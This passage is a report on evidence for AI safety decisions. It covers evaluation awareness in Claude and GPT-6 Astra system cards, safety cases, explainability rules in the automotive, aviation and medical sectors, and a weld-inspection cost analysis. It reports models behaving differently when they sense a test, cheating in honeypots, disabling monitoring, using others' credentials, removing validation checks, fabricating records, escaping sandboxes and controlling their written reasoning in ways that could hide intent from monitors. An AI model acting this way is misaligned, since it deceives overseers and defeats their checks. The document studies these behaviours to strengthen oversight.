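| | Probe score | Cheating score | Cheating score with the first number set to 0 |
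|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model Q | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The probe gives the same result for both models, but only model Q behaves differently because of the test. To find this out, researchers have to change the embedding and observe the output. Weakening a direction in the embedding is called inhibiting it. This is similar to covering a marker on an X-ray, except that researchers make the change inside the model instead of to the input.

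It also needs the same kind of control. Lowering model Q's second number by 2 without changing the first would also raise its cheating score to 2. If many random changes of the same size had this effect, the result would not be specific to evaluation awareness.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used gradient attributions to identify features that affected the output. These can estimate the effect of a small change in each feature without a separate run for each one. But a gradient can be 0 even when a larger change would affect the output, as with the fire alarm above its cap, so an important result needs to be confirmed by inhibiting the feature.

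### Inhibiting evaluation awareness in Claude

Anthropic reported two uses of internal analysis in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It monitored the model's features to follow up isolated cases in which the model had left out information in alignment tests, including worrying information about Anthropic. It also inhibited the model's representations of evaluation awareness. A separate section of the card describes how the model's internal representations conflate role-play with deception. A feature's name should therefore not be trusted on its own, because a "deception" feature that also responds to a fictional villain would raise false alarms.

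Anthropic reports an extension of the inhibition experiments in the card for Claude Opus 4.6. It repeated its automated behavioural audit with evaluation awareness inhibited, and ran tests of agentic misalignment (harmful actions by a model working as an agent), deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. A higher biology score under inhibition could mean that the model had been hiding its ability, while a lower one could mean that the inhibition had damaged the model.

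*Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting the model's awareness of being tested produced "modest increases" in certain forms of misbehaviour. That awareness had therefore made some test results look slightly better than they otherwise would have. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the distortion was small, but expects later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

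Anthropic later reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this had only modest effects on behaviour so far. The first finding concerns whether the information is present, and the second whether the model uses it. A safety case needs both, because perfect probe accuracy is consistent with either model P or model Q.

### The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2

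Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card includes a larger internal analysis, which cheema examines in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. A judge model then scored each transcript for evaluation awareness on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal readouts link this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or higher was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

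cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. The wording also leaves unclear how common awareness was. The first objection is the more serious one for a release decision. Suppose 20 of 1,000 audit transcripts contain misbehaviour, and awareness shaped a choice in 430. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in a tenth of those 430, the model would have misbehaved in 63 transcripts without it, more than three times as many. If awareness changed only the tone of the answers, the number would still be 20. The 43% figure is compatible with both.

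A judge's assessment that awareness shaped a choice is also weaker evidence than inhibition, because only inhibition changes the awareness and reruns the scenario. If the judge and the audited model come from the same family, they may share blind spots.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), an outsider, measured the effect of a prompt change in a honeypot, an environment that offers an obvious chance to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2 and from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from one environment, but it shows that the direction and size of an effect can be measured without access to the model's internals.

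Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The model succeeded in 61.3% of runs where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, but the result means that a developer cannot correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every test score.

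### GPT-6 Astra without internal analysis

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra contains no internal analysis. The alignment assessment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

In the largest comparison, OpenAI regenerated the final turn of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, once with Astra and once with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A language model simulated the tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

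The gap may partly reflect what the monitor could detect, because OpenAI used the chain of thought to judge misbehaviour and found that Astra's contains less incriminating information than Sol's. The two models would have misbehaved equally often if the monitor detected Astra's serious misbehaviour at only 47% of the rate it detected Sol's. That would be a large difference, and monitors given only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. But monitors given both actions and reasoning generally did worse on Astra.

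OpenAI also tested whether a model can control its chain of thought on request, for example by alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, Astra described a sunlit desk, as instructed, and still answered an unrelated question correctly. A model that can do this could in principle hide an intention from anyone who reads its reasoning. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text.

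Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding turns, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This exclusion does not account for awareness that a model did not express. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found expressed awareness in 41.1% to 50.6% of samples, depending on how much reasoning Astra did. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

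A probe could help detect unexpressed awareness, and inhibiting that awareness could show whether the 57% reduction persists. OpenAI lists monitoring internal activations among the alternatives it is investigating. It also promises not to accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it gives no figure for the limit in that commitment.

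### Why developers combine several kinds of evidence

Developers combine methods because each has known gaps. Infobae reports that OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare models and detect regressions, but acknowledges that a model may reason about how the tests are graded. OpenAI therefore also observes models during training and use, and gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Those audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks and fabricated records.

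Anthropic gives a similar reason. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic therefore also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research. It rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1.

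Several kinds of evidence protect against error only if they do not fail together, as with the two smoke sensors. Evaluation awareness could distort fixed tests, external tests and audits in the same way. Inhibiting this awareness addresses the problem directly, while a probe can at least detect it. Observations from real use are less affected, but they become available late.

Events outside the planned tests have affected Anthropic's conclusion. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not a finding from analysis of a model's internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the "low" rating and refers readers to the August 2026 risk report for the argument.

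Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives most weight to behaviour. It describes the automated behavioural audit as the company's most comprehensive alignment test and reports the best scores so far. In the same audit, 36% of the model's transcripts later received a score of 6 or higher for evaluation awareness. A reader would need both the audit scores and this percentage to judge the result.

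### Release documents compared with a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists "mechanistic" evidence, which includes internal analysis, among seven families of evidence for a safety case. System cards contain much evidence, but the argument connecting it to a claim is often harder to find.

| A reviewer's question | Anthropic's documents | OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra |
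|---|---|---|
| What is the main claim about alignment? | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How is it divided? | Numbered claims, updated with each release | Results by topic |
| What does internal analysis contribute? | Evidence on whether behaviour in tests is representative | Nothing in the alignment assessment |
| What limits do the developers state? | Frequent suspicion of tests makes real behaviour harder to predict | No failures in one test does not establish reliability elsewhere |
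| Who outside the company tested the model? | METR and others | UK AISI, Apollo Research and others |

OpenAI's claim is comparative, like the performance claim for the ventilator network. A model can be better than its predecessor and still not be safe enough. OpenAI maintains its card after release, as a safety case requires. Six days after publication, it added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and dated the change.

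Anthropic's numbered claims are closer to a safety case. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi describes how Anthropic updated them for Mythos 5.2. The model's stronger covert abilities are relevant to claim 1, but Anthropic judged them too limited to invalidate it. Greater capability also weakened parts of claims 3 and 4, but Anthropic considered those conclusions more than adequately supported. Anthropic left the other claims, up to claim 8, unchanged.

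This lets a reader trace a change in the model to the claim it affects. The blogger objects that a developer can dismiss each small change and keep using an argument that is no longer credible. If every release removed a tenth of the remaining safety margin, five releases would remove 41% of the original margin, even though no single step looked serious. Anthropic could guard against this by comparing each model with the one in the last full review, and by stating in advance which results would overturn a claim. The blogger asks for thresholds of this kind in the biology and cybersecurity assessments, but tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low.

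Outsiders can check internal analysis less easily than behaviour. peralice needed only access to the released model, but nobody can repeat the 43% analysis without the model's weights, which Anthropic does not publish. Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties verify the evidence in a safety case before approval. For a probe or an inhibition experiment, such a reviewer would need access to the model and a record of several details:

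- the layer, the training examples and the probe's accuracy on new prompts
- the strength of the inhibition and its effect on ordinary tasks
- the change in misbehaviour, with its uncertainty, and the change produced by random directions of the same size.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the evidence

A complete safety case would still not show that the people who approve a release understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that writing a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence of its writers' understanding, but that time pressure and AI-generated documents have weakened that connection.

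They propose that the decision-maker write a personal understanding statement covering the decision, the choice of how to frame it, the system in its setting, and the safety justification. For each of these, the decision-maker has to show an ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and to record what they do not understand and whether it matters. A separate document lists the simplifications in the safety justification, with an argument that they are true enough for the decision.

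A release that relied on inhibition would need such an entry. Researchers who inhibit one direction assume that it carries most of the model's evaluation awareness. If the model also represents awareness in a second direction, inhibiting the first may change little, and the result would look the same as if evaluation awareness had no effect on behaviour. A decision-maker who understood the experiment could predict this and ask what the researchers had done to look for other directions.

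Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on a published argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They devised tests of understanding but have not tried them on decision-makers, so it is unknown whether the tests can detect someone who has only memorised the documents. They also found that a company like the one in their example would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, on which it could build its own argument. Frontier developers do not currently give their customers one.

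## What standards and regulators ask developers to record

In established industries, laws, standards and regulators' guidance determine what a developer has to record. A law binds everyone within its scope, while a standard is binding only if a law, a contract or a regulator requires compliance with it. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Technical reports contain only information. Many of these texts mention explainability, but none of those discussed here requires a particular method, such as SHAP or integrated gradients.

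### Cars, aircraft and the EU AI Act

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes safety standards for cars. ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, covers hazards caused by faults, such as a short circuit or a programming error. It was written for conventional software and does not require developers to explain a learned model. ISO 21448 (2022) replaced ISO/PAS 21448, which applied when Fahmy and colleagues developed HUDD. It covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a working network misreads a turned head. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger such errors and evaluate the risk. Error clusters can suggest conditions to examine, but the standard does not require them.

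ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is specific to AI in road vehicles. It calls for an assurance argument, much like a safety case, and treats explainability as one of several properties that may matter. Developers choose whether and how to use explanations. The document is a publicly available specification, a provisional form that ISO must replace or withdraw within six years.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which covers AI in safety functions more generally, including machinery and process plants, describes the degree of transparency and explainability as a factor that affects risk. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. Its committee later drafted a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with a part on requirements.

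The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes explanations for people who develop, certify or investigate a system from explanations for people who operate it. An engineer may want attribution scores for thousands of images, while a pilot needs a short explanation in time to act on it. The concept paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal rules that build on it.

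Article 11 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act require developers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, the main design choices and the relevance of its parameters. Article 13 requires instructions that help users interpret the output and, where applicable, describe the system's ability to explain it. A developer could use attribution scores for either purpose, but the Act does not require them. Cars and aircraft fall largely under their own sectors' laws instead.

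These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

### Patterns for the safety argument

Developers who use explanations can structure their assurance argument using published patterns. Ward and Habli (2020) offer one in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems*. Its top claim is that a model is interpretable enough for its context. To support this claim, the developer argues that the explanation uses the right method and format for the time, setting and audience.

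A heatmap of an X-rayed weld might satisfy the pattern when an engineer studies it before approval, but not when an inspector has ten seconds per weld, so the developer would have to make a separate argument for each use. Faithfulness fits under the claim about the method, because a method that misrepresents the model is wrong for any audience.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, covers the development of a learned component in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. For each stage, it lists the documents to produce and provides an argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its safety requirements concern performance and robustness, so explanations are optional supporting evidence. AMLAS is guidance, and a regulator may accept a different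 structure.

The EU-funded project SAFEXPLAIN, which ran from 2022 to 2025, tried to bring explanation methods into existing safety processes. It produced a development process for safety-related AI, reusable safety designs, and software for monitoring and explaining neural networks, and applied them in demonstrators for trains, spacecraft and cars. A demonstrator can show that the process is workable, but a manufacturer would still have to make a safety case for its own product.

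### Gaps in the rules for medical AI

In the UK, AI intended for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates it under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These regulations do not cover explainability, transparency or interpretability, as MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) notes. In the AI Airlock scheme, MHRA and manufacturers use real products to test how well the rules work. Four products completed the pilot.

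The most specific text is BS/AAMI 34971 (2023), a guide to applying the medical risk-management standard ISO 14971 to machine learning. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, the guide recommends that explanations include feature weightings where possible. If a system is too opaque to explain fully, developers should justify the opacity and add other safeguards. The guide does not set out what a clinician, a patient or a regulator should each receive. The MHRA also notes that many devices already in use, including some in high-risk settings, are not fully explainable.

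OncoFlow, one of the four products, supports meetings where specialists decide on cancer treatment. It extracts facts from medical reports and matches them to treatment guidelines. Its developers worked with 9,000 histopathology and 3,000 radiology reports from breast-cancer patients in London, and the best version extracted relevant facts with up to 90% accuracy.

SHAP ranked distant metastasis and HER2 status (a tumour property that affects the choice of drugs) as the most influential features. LIME gave the most weight to lymph nodes and tumour size for the treatment suggestions. An oncologist would expect all of these to matter, so the rankings are plausible. The case study does not report a faithfulness test, such as deleting a highly ranked term and a random term from the same report and comparing the effects.

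The developers also had the model write out its reasoning, which they say gave insight into its logic. The experiments with hints in prompts are a reason to doubt this, because models' written reasoning often omitted the hints that had changed their answers. OncoFlow's quotations from the guidelines are easier to verify. A clinician can compare a recommendation with the quoted passage, which is useful even if the model's account of its reasoning is wrong. This comparison is also necessary, because 3.4% of outputs contained invented content.

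In a survey of 16 clinicians, 12 said it was extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning, and 15 valued knowing how the model weighted clinical features. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning and three were satisfied with a brief summary. These answers can guide the format of an explanation, but they can't establish whether it is faithful to the model.

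Experts at an MHRA workshop in March 2025 pointed out that SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining, and suggested comparing several methods to see where they agree. But agreement can be weak evidence, since both SHAP and LIME failed to reveal the use of race by a classifier that Slack and colleagues built to hide it. Workshop participants also asked for a standard template for explainability statements, which describe in plain language how a product works.

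OncoFlow's developers wrote such a statement with the MHRA. They also logged every recommendation, user interaction and source document with a unique identifier. An investigator could use this log to reconstruct what the system had retrieved before a wrong recommendation.

The pilot report recommends that the MHRA publish high-level expectations for explainability, with examples of suitable methods and documents. Neither the report nor the workshop summary is formal guidance, so manufacturers cannot treat either as a list of what the regulator will accept.

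### How clinicians responded to a model and its explanations

Another expert group convened by the MHRA examined explanations from three models that predict heart attack risk. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's four workshops and a pilot study. The models used 22 variables from the records of 10,000 synthetic patients.

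| Model | AUC | High-risk patients found | Correct among those flagged | Highest-ranked features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 78% | 46% | Angina or heart attack, atrial fibrillation, rheumatoid arthritis |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 83% | 83% | Age, angina or heart attack, weight |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 75% | 43% | Angina or heart attack, age, atrial fibrillation |

The regulators took the different rankings as a reason to compare several models before choosing one. But each ranking came from a different method. For logistic regression, Alattal and colleagues used the odds ratio, which measures the effect of a one-unit increase in a feature. If each year of age multiplied the odds by 1.08, 30 years would multiply them by about ten, but age would still rank below living in the North East of England, which had an odds ratio of 1.98. To find out whether the models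 themselves differ, someone would have to apply one ranking method to all three.

The workshops also showed that an explanation can seem sensible even when the prediction is wrong. The neural network was 97% confident that one low-risk patient was at high risk. LIME attributed this to the patient's age, a history of atrial fibrillation and other recognised risk factors, which the experts considered clinically valid reasons. Clinicians also found the LIME charts slow to interpret, though the data scientists had thought them simple.

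In the pilot study, eight clinicians who were not in the expert group assessed ten synthetic patients. They diagnosed each patient, then saw the neural network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations. The majority diagnosis was correct for all five high-risk patients but only one of the five low-risk patients. The network was correct for four patients in each risk group.

The clinicians disagreed with the network on six patients and switched to its answer for five of them. One of the five was a high-risk patient the network had wrongly classified as low-risk. If the other four were the low-risk patients it had classified correctly, the clinicians' correct diagnoses rose from six to nine. The regulators still saw a possible sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny.

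The gain in accuracy is not enough to judge safety, because the errors have different consequences. Four patients might have avoided unnecessary treatment, while one might have gone without treatment they needed. The sample was also unusual because half of the ten patients were at high risk, whereas the performance figures imply about 13 to 15% in the whole data set. At a rate of 13%, the network and any clinician who always followed it would miss about 33 of the 130 high-risk patients in every 1,000.

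The pilot cannot show whether the explanations caused the clinicians to change their minds, because they saw the prediction and confidence at the same time as the explanations. A larger study could show some clinicians only the prediction and others the prediction with an explanation. It should include enough wrong predictions to measure whether explanations help clinicians reject them. The network had the lowest AUC of the three models. Logistic regression, which people can read directly, did better, so following Rudin's advice to start with a readable model would not have lowered AUC compared with the network on this data.

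### Human review after release

Clinicians who catch errors in a trial may stop catching them once they trust the product. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) therefore advises manufacturers to monitor human review throughout a product's life. One of its seven cases is TORTUS, which drafts clinical notes from speech and had a precision of 0.989 in real use. Workshop participants expected users to check such a reliable product less carefully, which could make the remaining errors harder to catch. They suggested tracking how long users spend on each review and how much they edit.

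The pilot had already tested a related measure using FAMOS, a monitoring dashboard from the company Newton's Tree that records how often staff agree with an AI product. The dashboard showed that staff at one hospital were relying too heavily on AI, partly because of fatigue, time pressure and inexperience.

Staff may agree with an AI product because it is right, so a high agreement rate does not prove over-reliance. But if the product is wrong in 5% of cases and staff disagree with it in only 1%, they accept at least four fifths of its errors. A safety case that counts human review as a safeguard should therefore record the product's error rate along with the agreement rate.

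The phase 2 report also shows why manufacturers should not rely on simulated tests alone. A TORTUS safeguard against manipulated prompts greatly reduced out-of-scope output in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because users were not trying to manipulate the system. An explanation method tested only on artificial inputs could also perform worse in real use, so developers should repeat its faithfulness test on inputs from real use.

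The report's four main recommendations call for guidance on planned software changes, intended purpose and performance metrics for diagnostic tests, and for clearer responsibility for products that are not medical devices. None of them concerns explanation methods. Like the pilot report, this report is not formal MHRA guidance.

### A proposal to put explanations into NHS safety documents

Suppliers of health software to the National Health Service (NHS) in England follow the safety standard DCB0129, and the organisations that use the software follow DCB0160. Together, the standards require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and monitoring after release, but they do not define how to document an AI model's explanations. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF) to fill this gap. The framework adds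 five checkpoints to the existing process without creating new documents.

Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Checkpoint | Document | Evidence to add | Sepsis example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Hazard log | Feature rankings for the whole model | Too much weight on age and white-cell count, too little on lactate and breathing rate |
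| Validation and verification | Clinical risk management file | Explanations of individual predictions | After retraining, LIME explanations fit the expected physiology |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinical evaluation report | Tests of the explanations with clinicians | Clinicians review contrasting cases on a dashboard |
| Risk control | Clinical safety case | Summary that links the findings to the remaining risks | No separate example |
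| Monitoring after release | Surveillance plan and reports | Checks for changes in the explanations | Regular audits of feature rankings |

At the first checkpoint, the developers used a feature ranking to identify a hazard. They inferred from the unbalanced weights that the model could miss patients with unusual symptoms. They entered this hazard in the log, analysed its possible effects, added training data and retrained the model. New SHAP results then showed a better balance of features.

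A better balance does not show that the hazard is smaller. Lactate could rise in the SHAP ranking even if the model missed 12 of 50 sepsis patients with a normal white-cell count before retraining and 11 after. The hazard log should therefore include the miss rate for these patients before and after retraining. The simulated example contains no such figures.

Monitoring a model's explanations after release could give an early warning if they suddenly change. A hospital may need weeks to confirm which patients had sepsis, but it can calculate feature rankings at once. SHAP and LIME explanations can vary between runs on an unchanged model, so, as with repeated prompts, only a change larger than that variation is worth investigating. Gigiu recommends recording how stable the explanations are and linking each one to a version of the model and data.

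ECSF is one independent researcher's proposal, not an NHS standard, and nobody has tested it in live use. Gigiu acknowledges this and treats explanations as supporting evidence alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. The framework cites Articles 61 and 62 of the EU AI Act for monitoring after release, as numbered in the 2021 draft. The final Act covers monitoring and incident reports in Articles 72 and 73, so adopters should update the reference.

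### A record for a weld-inspection network

Industrial regulators also have to decide how much evidence is enough. UK safety law expects companies to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefits. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to a network that inspects X-rays of welds. Three of the paper's five authors are affiliated with the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator.

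Welds hold together pipelines, pressure vessels and bridges, and a defect can grow until the steel fails. The network sorts X-rays into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (small gas pockets) and lack of penetration (missing weld metal). The results for 246 test images were:

| True state | Images | Classified correctly | Defect missed | Assigned a wrong defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound weld | 77 | 72 | Not applicable | 5 (four as porosity, one as cracking) |
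| Cracking | 64 | 62 | 2 | 0 |
| Porosity | 45 | 37 | 7 | 1 (as lack of penetration) |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The network classified 231 images (94%) correctly. The dangerous errors were the nine defective welds, out of 169, that it classified as sound.

To judge whether this is good enough, Di Francesco and colleagues compare the expected cost of using the network with that of a human inspector, whom they assume to be perfect. An inspection costs £350 and the repair of a weld with lack of penetration £3,000. The expected cost of a failure works out at £97,500. For a weld with lack of penetration, the calculation for the network runs roughly as follows:

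1. The network missed none of the 60 test images, but 60 images cannot show that it never will. The statistical method adds one imaginary image to each of the four possible results, so the estimated probability of a miss is 1 in 64.
2. A missed defect costs £97,500, which adds 97,500 / 64, or £1,523, to the expected cost.
3. Repairs, including needless ones after a wrong diagnosis, add about £2,977.
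4. The total is about £4,500, close to the published £4,502. With the inspector it is £3,350.

The inspector is therefore the better choice for these welds, even though the network made no errors on them. The calculation assumes that every missed defect later causes a failure and that inspectors never make mistakes, and both assumptions favour the inspector.

However, most welds are sound, and a hybrid scheme saves money on these. The inspector checks only the images that the network classifies as cracking or lack of penetration, which costs £44 per sound weld, compared with £350 if the inspector checks every image. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid scheme is cheaper overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

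Under this scheme, the inspector never sees an image that the network classifies as sound, so all nine missed defects would stay in service. The average cost does not show this weakness. The extra inspection prevents only needless or wrong repairs.

The published costs for porosity are about 12% higher than the test results imply. They would match those results if the network had classified 30 porosity images correctly instead of 37. Using the table's figures would lower the 84.5% threshold only to about 84%, but a reviewer should be able to trace the difference.

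Di Francesco and colleagues then explain the network's classification of one X-ray of a weld with lack of penetration. A gradient-based saliency map and a Grad-CAM map both highlight the dark line where weld metal is missing. The researchers generate a counterfactual by changing the pixels step by step until the network reports no anomaly, and some of the changes are on the dark line. They take the match between the saliency maps and the visible defect as evidence that the network's decision process is valid.

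The table arranges this evidence as a record for a safety case and marks what the paper leaves out.

| Field | Entry | Supplied by the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | For the X-ray examined, the output "lack of penetration" depends on the dark line where weld metal is missing | In broader form, as evidence of a valid decision process |
| Model version | Convolutional network built with the Flux library | Design and software only; **no version number** |
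| Method and settings | Saliency map, Grad-CAM, and a gradient-based counterfactual with the target "no anomaly" | Methods only; **no step size, number of steps or stopping rule** |
| Inputs examined | One correctly classified X-ray | Yes, but **not how it was chosen** |
| Faithfulness check | To do: cover the line in all 60 images of this defect, and cover random areas of the same size for comparison | **Not supplied** |
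| Result | Both maps highlight the line, and the counterfactual changes pixels there | Yes, as pictures without measurements |
| Limits | One image, one type of defect, no misclassified images | **Not supplied** for the explanations |
| Decision taken | Use the hybrid scheme if enough welds are sound, otherwise inspect every weld | Recommended on cost; **no deployment decision, and no decision based on the explanations** |
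| Reasons to repeat the analysis | Retraining, monitoring results, or operational changes that invalidate an assumption | Yes, for the safety case as a whole |
| Author, reviewer and date of the record | To be completed by the company | **Not supplied** |

The missing faithfulness check limits the claim most. The paper does not report what share of the counterfactual's change fell on the dark line, so faint changes elsewhere in the image may have altered the output. If covering the line changed the output in all 60 images and covering random areas did not, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the output depends on the line in at least about 95% of similar images.

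Another weakness is the choice of image, because the explanations concern the only defect that the network never missed. An engineer looking for hazards would start with the nine defective welds that the network classified as sound. If the seven missed porosity images all showed very small gas pockets, for example, the company could set a minimum size for automatic inspection or send faint images to the inspector.

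The record also needs to state measurable conditions for repeating the analysis. "Operational changes" could mean a new X-ray machine, thicker steel or a different welding process. The conditions should also include a change in the share of sound welds. If that share fell from 90% to 80%, inspecting every weld would become cheaper than the hybrid scheme, even with the same network.
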